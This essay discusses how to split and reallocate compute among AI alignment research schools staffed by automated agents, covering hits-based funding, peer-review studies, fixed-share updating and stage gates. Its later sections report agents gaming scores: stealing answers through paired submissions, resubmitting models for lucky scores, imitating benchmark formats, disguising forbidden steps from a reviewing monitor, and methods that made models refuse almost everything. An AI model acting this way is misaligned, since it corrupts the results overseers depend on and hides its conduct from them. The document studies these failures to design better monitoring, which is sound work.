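A reserved share keeps a school going whatever the allocator thinks of it, but doesn't determine which projects the school runs. Agent foundations could spend its whole reserved share on small extensions of old theorems. The training school, which needs no protection, may have a project that will probably fail but would change the field if it worked. Hits-based funding means backing such projects in any school, including the favoured one, because a few large successes ("hits") can make up for many failures.

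Karnofsky made the case for funding long shots in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who wants to do the most good has no reason to prefer either. He suspects that much of the best philanthropy is risky in this way. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when other funders were avoiding the subject. He admits in a footnote that people may remember such successes and forget many similar failures, though he doubts that there were many comparable philanthropists.

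### The rules that change

Karnofsky asks whether a given funding rule would have discouraged the biggest successes. He thinks requiring strong evidence, good odds or expert agreement would have, so he drops all three requirements. He also wants as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but seldom exceptional. He still asks how much good a project could do in the best plausible case and how much harm in the worst. He would also take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him.

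Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later restatement, keeps most of this. It puts more weight on clear goals, and the organisation does not fund a project if its staff aren't sure what success would look like. Staff also forecast each grant's odds and check the forecasts afterwards. The restatement cautions that the organisation's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. Since failed bets also have real costs, uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose the safer project.

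Long shots can look better than safe projects if a funder slightly overestimates their chance of success. In an invented example, ten safe projects worth 1 each produce 10, while ten long shots, each with a 3 per cent chance of producing 40, produce 12 on average. If the true chance is 2.5 per cent, the long shots also average 10. Nobody can tell 2.5 per cent from 3 per cent by judgement, and doing so from a track record would take more than 4,000 finished projects. A funder should therefore want a much larger margin than 12 against 10 before preferring the long shots.

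### Choosing long shots with a school's reward model

A reward model is usually trained to predict a school's average rating of a project. Ranking projects by that average removes most long shots.

| Project | The five scores | Average | Average of the top two | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat a known method on a larger model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
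| B: a new theory of how networks store goals | 2, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 2 |
| C: a claimed shortcut for reading any network | 2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.60 | 2 |

Ranking by the average score puts A first, ranking by the upper tail (here the top two scores) puts B first, and ranking by disagreement, measured by the standard deviation, puts C first. If one rater's strong backing is enough, B and C tie.

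Funding projects by how much raters disagree is the weakest of these rules, because it treats a project that one rater loves and four dislike the same as one that four love and one dislikes. A school that wants long shots is looking for strong support, which the highest scores measure directly. Using the upper tail of scores is a little safer than relying on a single backer, since one rater's enthusiasm may be a mistake or a favour to a friend.

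None of these rules works with a model that outputs only the school's average score. Training one model per rater on the scale that Gu and colleagues used would take five raters up to 2,500 hours in total, five times as many as training one model for the school. The highest of five predicted scores is also often the highest only because of prediction error, especially when agents submit a thousand ideas.

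It takes fewer resources to ask each rater how likely each idea is to work and how much it would be worth if it did. The school's model then predicts both answers, and the school ranks ideas by the product of the two. With a single mark from −2 to +2, a rater can't show that one idea is worth forty times another, and has to combine risk and reward privately. Bento and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment to test whether changing how reviewers score proposals reveals an aversion to risk that a single overall score hides.

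The reward model would then only draw up a shortlist. Five raters could read 40 shortlisted ideas in about 50 hours. Each rater could have one or two wildcards, votes that fund a project whatever the others think, as reviewers on some grant panels already do. Wildcards would be limited so that raters couldn't fund all their friends' projects.

TIGER's reward would also need to change, because it subtracts up to a point for low feasibility, which penalises long shots before anyone ranks them. For this part of the budget, the school could drop that penalty and keep the one for misreporting the literature. It should probably not train agents on the highest predicted scores, because they would learn to write for whichever rater is most easily impressed.

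### What science funders have found

Average reviewer ratings are a better guide to a project's success than their critics suggest. *Does peer review choose the best science?* reports that, among grants the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers. A school should therefore still choose most of its projects by average rating.

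Reviewers do seem to mark down risk, though. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 evaluators, who read 15 each. More novel proposals scored lower, mainly because of the most novel fifth. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a gap of about one point out of ten between the nearest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults in work they know well. They can't rule out that very novel research is worse on average.

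If that carries over to alignment, a school's own raters will be its harshest judges, and outsiders may give higher marks partly because they notice less. *Peer review* (2022) found that in mock reviews, a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did. UNU-MERIT (2021), a research institute, found that researchers with a history of novel papers were less likely to win grants from a prestigious Swiss programme.

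Novelty and risk differ, however. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles using four measures of risk, including whether a grant's papers tended to be either breakthroughs or failures and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants were renewed 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure, while more novel grants were renewed more often. A reward model's novelty score is therefore a poor way to find long shots. The study covers only scientists who had already won a grant, which may explain why its result on novelty differs from that of Boudreau and colleagues.

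The best evidence on letting one person overrule reviewers comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors serve three-year terms, read outside reviews of every proposal, and mostly choose for themselves. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 proposals. About half of the funded projects would not have been funded if the agency had picked the proposals with the highest average scores.

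Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to fund those whose reviewers disagreed. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, this effect weakened and the effect of the highest score grew stronger. Once they accounted for the highest score, a low score from one reviewer made little difference. The directors seem to have wanted at least one reviewer to champion a proposal, and to have tolerated disagreement as a side effect.

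Among 165 finished projects, those with low scores produced papers, patent applications and commercial deals about as often as the others, but projects with a very critical reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The directors' choices therefore did little harm in the short run. Whether they led to more major successes is unknown, because energy technologies take decades to prove successful and nobody can observe what the rejected high scorers would have achieved.

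Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested whether disagreement predicted citations for 227 funded biomedical applications. The average score predicted citations, but disagreement predicted neither higher citations nor a mix of more failures and more big successes. Disagreement in this sample nearly always meant one bad score among good ones, because an application with a single enthusiast never had a high enough average to be funded. The study is evidence against ranking applications by disagreement, but it doesn't test ranking them by strong support from individual reviewers.

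Scientists want more contested projects, those reviewers disagree about, than funders choose. In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented review scores. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale if the variance of the scores was one higher, and this preference was strongest in their own field. When the budget shrank, they cut contested projects first. These choices were hypothetical, but the last result suggests that a school should fix its long-shot budget in advance to protect it when money is short.

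Venture capitalists follow a similar rule. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that at major firms one partner's strong support is enough for an early-stage investment, while later-stage investments need a majority. The partners say they do this to catch outliers, which may excel in some respects and be badly flawed in others. This suggests that a school could fund a cheap first experiment if it has one strong supporter, and use average scores to decide on expensive follow-ups.

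A funder that takes more risk should expect more hits and more flops. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a comparison in which scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, produced more of both than similar scientists funded by the NIH.

### The recognition problem

Ten long shots, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, all fail 74 per cent of the time. A funder can accept that if the occasional hit is big enough and reviewers recognise it. If reviewers recognise a hit with probability r, the ten long shots are worth 12 × r on average. The safe projects are worth 10, so they are better whenever r is below 10/12, or 83 per cent. If a second hit would add nothing to the first, the long shots are worth only 10.5 even with perfect recognition, and reviewers would have to recognise about 95 per cent of hits for the long shots to match the safe projects.

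Reviewers can also accept a failure as a hit. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of true hits and wrongly accept 5 per cent of failures. Because failures are much more common, only 36 per cent of the hits they accept are real. Ten long shots produce on average about 0.27 recognised hits and 0.485 false ones, so their average value is 10.8 minus 0.485 times the damage from one false hit. If that damage exceeds the value of about 1.6 safe projects, the safe set is better.

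In most fields that use hits-based funding, hits are easy to recognize and false ones are eventually exposed. When the nonprofit March of Dimes paid for Jonas Salk's polio research, the test was whether vaccinated children still caught polio. A start-up that investors overrate runs out of money. But much of alignment consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, and the relevant test may not come until someone builds a dangerous system. An agent-foundations agent might write a correct account of how goals survive self-modification that its reviewers find unconvincing. Another might write an elegant but mistaken account that persuades a developer to release a system it should have held back. The damage could far exceed the value of 1.6 safe projects.

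Even on easier problems, the best method from Wen and colleagues' agents did much worse at checking code than at the task they developed it for. The researchers could see this because a computer scored both. With a conceptual result, the only check might be the judgment of the same raters who already liked it.

### Replies

The threshold depends heavily on the invented payoff. If a hit is worth 100 instead of 40, the long shots are worth 30 on average, and the safe set is better only if reviewers recognise less than a third of hits. Someone who thinks one school might solve most of the problem in a single step has much less reason to worry about recognition. But Coefficient Giving suspects that estimates this large are optimistic, and a bigger breakthrough may do more damage if it's false.

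Reviewers also undervalue safe projects. If they correctly credit only 90 per cent of the value of safe results, the threshold for long shots falls from 83 to 75 per cent. It falls less where safe projects have benchmarks, as many in the training school do.

A missed hit may also be found later. Suppose reviewers recognise 70 per cent of hits at once and half of the rest later, when they are worth half as much. That is equivalent to recognising 77.5 per cent at once, which is still below the threshold. If they recognise 80 per cent at once, the equivalent is 85 per cent, just above it. A school should keep a searchable record of rejected results even if it stays below the threshold, because doing so takes little effort.

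Requiring two independent reviews reduces false hits from 5 per cent of failures to 0.25 per cent, but it also reduces the share of true hits recognised from 90 to 81 per cent, which is too low. A better safeguard is to limit what follows from a claimed hit. If acceptance leads only to more tests, a false hit wastes some compute and reviewers' time. It does serious harm only if a developer relies on it.

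Some hits are hard to find but easy to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so agents in the formal-guarantees school can attempt many unlikely theorems with little risk of accepting a false one. People still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions describe real systems, but that is a narrower question than whether a whole theory of agency is right. Interpretability researchers can likewise check a long shot's predictions by changing the network. A school should spend its long-shot money on projects like these first, and choose champions' projects from among them.

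Coefficient Giving's rule about success is the useful one for the remainder. Before a long shot starts, its champion should write down a result that would count as success, and at least one rater who voted against the project should agree that it would. This excludes some good ideas whose success nobody can describe in advance, and agent foundations would probably lose the most.

A school can also test its reviewers by mixing correct proofs, experiments and arguments with copies that contain a planted error, and recording how often the reviewers tell them apart. If they truly recognise 90 per cent of the sound items, about 80 of those would be enough to show that the rate is above 83 per cent. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than those agents make when trying to please a reward model, so the result would be an upper limit for the reviewers' accuracy on real work. If even that limit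 is below the threshold, the school should run safe projects until it has better ways to check.

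## Moving compute between schools as results arrive

Every split described so far is a starting position. After a few months, the allocator has to decide which of the agents' results justify moving compute from one school to another.

High scores from a school's own reward model don't justify giving that school more compute, because over-optimisation can raise the scores while the work gets worse. The school with the most compute can also train its agents longest, so an allocator who followed these scores would mostly send more compute to the schools that already had the most.

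### Results that should change the allocator's mind

A result should change the credences only if some schools expected it more than others. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The researchers proposed fixes for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

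Even at face value, this result is little evidence of which school is right, because an interpretability researcher would also have expected training aimed at some deception tests to improve scores on similar ones. It is some evidence about the training school's returns curve, since agents that cost about $4 an hour in model fees produced measurable gains. The schools would probably disagree about whether those gains persist through long training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

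The table compares the signals an allocator could use.

| Signal | Typical delay | Schools that can supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an outcome-gradable problem | Hours or days | Mostly training and oversight, and interpretability | Agents exploit the scorer |
| Milestone fixed in advance | Months | All | A school can choose easy milestones |
| Prediction on which schools differ | Weeks to years | Those that make claims about present systems | Few questions resolve soon |

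A problem is outcome-gradable if a direct measurement can show whether a solution worked, without expert judgement. Such scores are most useful when several schools work on the same problem, because a score on one problem can't be compared with a score on another. The weak-to-strong task was a small example. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found used an idea from interpretability. It looked for a pattern of activity in the student model that separates true answers from false ones, and used that pattern to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. It recovered 0.93 of the performance gap, while a method that trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident in recovered 0.68. Agent foundations has no obvious method to test on a task like this.

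Milestones suit every school, but reaching one is strong evidence only if the school would probably have missed it had its approach been wrong. Outsiders should therefore estimate beforehand how likely the school is to reach its milestone if its approach is right, and how likely if it is wrong. If they put those chances at 95 and 90 per cent, success raises a credence of 25 per cent in the school only to 26 per cent. The wording of the milestone also has to stay fixed. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, and froze the text so that the agent could not rewrite its reasons to fit the result.

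Results that the schools predict differently are the most direct evidence about their views. Suppose interpretability researchers put the chance of some experimental result at 80 per cent, and the other three schools put it at 40. If the result occurs, the allocator's credence in the interpretability school's view rises from 25 to 40 per cent. If it doesn't, that credence falls to 10 per cent. The allocator considers the two outcomes equally likely, so the school gains no credence on average by making the prediction.

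### Bandits and the fixed-share rule

Mathematicians call the general difficulty the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best earns the most now, but a better one may look bad after a few unlucky plays. Good strategies mostly play the machine that looks best so far and occasionally return to the others. The usual versions of the problem assume that payouts arrive immediately, share the same units and have fixed odds. None of these assumptions holds for schools of alignment.

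Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dropped the last assumption. They considered a forecaster who combines the predictions of several experts, where one expert may be best for a while and then another. Their fixed-share rule keeps a weight for each expert and updates it in two steps after every round. For schools, with credence w and N schools, the rule is

v = w × L / (sum of w × L over all schools)

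new w = α / N + (1 − α) × v

Here L is the probability that the school's view gave to what happened. The first step is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Herbster and Warmuth's version uses e^(−η × loss) in place of L, where η (eta) sets how strongly each round counts. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) note in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* that this becomes Bayes' rule when η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. The second step takes a fraction α (alpha) of the total and divides it equally. IISc's *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015) interpret α as the rate at which the best expert changes.

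In the running example, the interpretability school has just won its bet, and the allocator sets α at 8 per cent.

| Step | Training and oversight | Interpretability | Formal guarantees | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Multiplied by 2 for interpretability (total 125) | 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Divided by 1.25 | 40 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| After sharing 8 per cent equally | 38.8 | 38.8 | 13.0 | 9.4 |

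Each school gives up 8 per cent of its share and receives 2 percentage points back, which is a net gain for the two smallest. The benefit shows up over several rounds. Suppose agent foundations starts at 10 per cent and loses five bets in a row, each with evidence half as likely on its view as on the others'. Bayes' rule alone cuts its share to 0.35 per cent, and two winning bets, each with evidence twice as likely on its view, raise it only to 1.4 per cent. With the redistribution, its share falls to 3.9 per cent and recovers to 17 per cent after the same two wins.

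The allocator still has to turn these credences into compute. At ρ = 0.5, where shares follow the squares of the credences, the split moves from 725, 181, 65 and 29 units to 461, 461, 52 and 27. A single successful prediction would take 264 units from the training school, which seems far too many. Limiting how much any school can lose in one round would give its people time to finish experiments.

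Fixed share also changes the credences when no evidence arrives. If the allocator applies the rule every three months for two years without new evidence, credences of 50, 25, 15 and 10 drift to about 38, 25, 20 and 17. Because the shares are equal, a school can also gain by splitting in two. Bousquet and Warmuth studied versions that mix in the weights from earlier rounds. If the allocator used one of these, starting from its own credences, quiet rounds would change nothing and a school's two halves would together receive only what the whole school had.

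Setting a minimum for each credence has much the same effect. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, compared the rule with one that keeps every weight at or above α/N, and found nearly the same guarantee for both. The minimum has to apply to the credence as well as to the compute. Otherwise a school could keep its reserved 100 units while its credence sank to 0.01%, and it would then need a long run of good results to get any more.

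### Slow, noisy and biased feedback

Fixed share needs many rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, when the settings are well chosen and the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, the rule's loss over any stretch of τ rounds exceeds that of the best single option by at most

√(τ/2 × ln(e × N × τ))

With four schools and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 68, or 7 per cent of the largest possible loss. An allocator who updates every three months for three years has only 12 rounds, and the limit is 5.4, or 45 per cent, so it guarantees very little. Some rounds also provide less information than others. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train. The researchers warn that harder failures may appear only when a system works for days, so each observation would take many long runs.

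The rule also assumes that the allocator sees every option's loss in every round, even for options nobody chose, whereas a gambler sees only the result of the slot machine he played. Forecasts come closer to meeting this condition than research results do. The agent foundations school can forecast the result of an interpretability experiment that it has no compute to run, so the allocator can score its forecasts in every round. Whether the school's own projects work will still depend on the compute it gets.

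Noise matters because the allocator has to guess how strong the evidence is. Suppose agents write five papers that share one untested assumption, and the allocator treats each paper's results as twice as likely if the training school is right. It then multiplies that school's odds by 32, when the right factor may be closer to 2. Lowering η protects crudely against this. With η at 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 2 counts as about 1.4, and the winning bet raises interpretability from 25 to 32 per cent instead of 40, before the sharing step.

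Each school has a stake in the results it reports. A school that reports only its successful predictions will gain credence however bad its theory is, so the allocator should count only questions that it registered beforehand. A school could also protect itself by copying its rivals' forecasts, since evidence that every school considers equally likely doesn't change their relative credence. Each school should therefore have to name some questions on which it expects to disagree with the others. Even honest forecasts favour schools whose questions resolve quickly, so early shifts in compute will mostly involve the training and interpretability schools.

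### Stage gates and stopping rules

Within a school, compute can move much faster. A stage gate releases a project's compute in parts, each depending on a test that the allocator or the school fixed beforehand. Suppose one project in ten is sound, and each takes 100 units of compute, of which a pilot uses 10. If the pilot passes 90 per cent of sound projects and 30 per cent of the others, ten projects use 424 units on average and deliver 0.9 sound results, or 471 units for each. Without the gate, each sound result takes 1,000 units. If the pilot passes half of the sound projects and half of the others, each sound result takes 1,100 units, more than with no gate. Pilots for a theory of agency may well be this uninformative.

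A gate also has to be sensitive enough to detect the failures it is meant to catch. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, using 200 to 300 questions on each of three tests. On the instruction-following test, all ten reported methods lowered scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten passed because, with so few questions, the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

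Their teams of agents each worked for up to 48 hours and stopped earlier if performance levelled off. This rule suits a search that produces a score after every attempt, though Cai and colleagues found that fresh copies of an agent could often improve on runs that had levelled off. In a slower project, the usual mistake is to check the results too often. If an allocator tests a useless method at the 5 per cent significance level after each of five rounds, and funds it at the first positive result, it will fund that method about 14 per cent of the time. The school should decide in advance how many times it will check and use a stricter threshold for each check.

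Stopping on scores alone can also end good projects. Evolutionary search, which picks and modifies ideas according to their scores, may drop a whole direction if an idea scores below zero because its training run became numerically unstable. An agent that reads the training log can recognise the fault, change the settings and run the idea again, and may recover a strong result. Wen and colleagues drew this lesson from their development runs and did not test it at full scale. They also report that ideas based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones, so a low score might also mean that the model was too small.

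Before a gate closes a project, someone other than its champion should read the log and judge which of these explanations is most likely. This review can also become an excuse to continue a failing project, because an inventive agent can blame almost any failure on the settings. One diagnosis and one rerun, on a budget fixed in advance, seems a fair limit.

### How agents game the scores

The agents in Wen and colleagues' study found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On the coding task, they worked out which language model had probably written each solution and which models were usually right. They also wrote tests and ran the code, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Some trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used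 it to train the next model.

Some agents stole answers by submitting their predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found others. Tests on harder questions from the same kind of source didn't expose the shortcuts on the maths and coding tasks, because the same patterns held in those questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

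Chen and colleagues designed their August 2026 system to guard against these tricks. Agents submit a trained model instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator scores it on held-out benchmark questions. The operating system keeps these questions in an account that the agents can't read. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reads each method's code before it runs and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a stronger model. The score is the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved.

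Afterwards, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 (2.4 per cent) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some agents did more than one. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not do so.

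The study also shows what can happen when compute is allocated according to a single score. When Chen and colleagues gave a team one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't optimised for, the same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. On jailbreaks, some methods raised the safety score by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. A separate check on harmless requests caught these methods.

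Even with several benchmarks, differences between scores near the top of a leaderboard were a poor guide to behaviour in a separate test. Chen and colleagues took methods from four points on each of two leaderboards, one for deception and one for prompt injection. They ran each method through Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and a judge model grades the behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Eight methods are too few to show whether gains stop at the middle or only slow down. Still, an allocator shouldn't move compute because one school's best score is slightly ahead of another's.

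### Warning signs for the allocator

Each of these signs can appear while every school reports progress, so the allocator should take the measurements on a fixed schedule.

- Compute drifts towards whatever is easiest to measure. Record what fraction of all compute goes to projects with an automatic score, and compare it with the fraction at the start. If it rises while the credences stay the same, speed of feedback is probably deciding the split.
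- The schools' outputs converge. Remove the labels from 100 recent pieces of work, 25 from each school, and ask experts to sort them by school. Guessing would get a quarter right. A sample of this size measures their success rate to within about ten points, so a fall from 60 to 35 per cent is a real change.
- Scores rise without outside confirmation. Every round, have people from other schools rate a fresh sample without knowing its score, and run one audit that no agent has optimised against. Plot both beside the school's own scores and look for the point at which the lines separate.
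- The monitors stop finding cheats. Agents may have stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Plant a few known cheats among the records, including some that leave no trace in the agent's written reasoning, and count how many the monitors catch.
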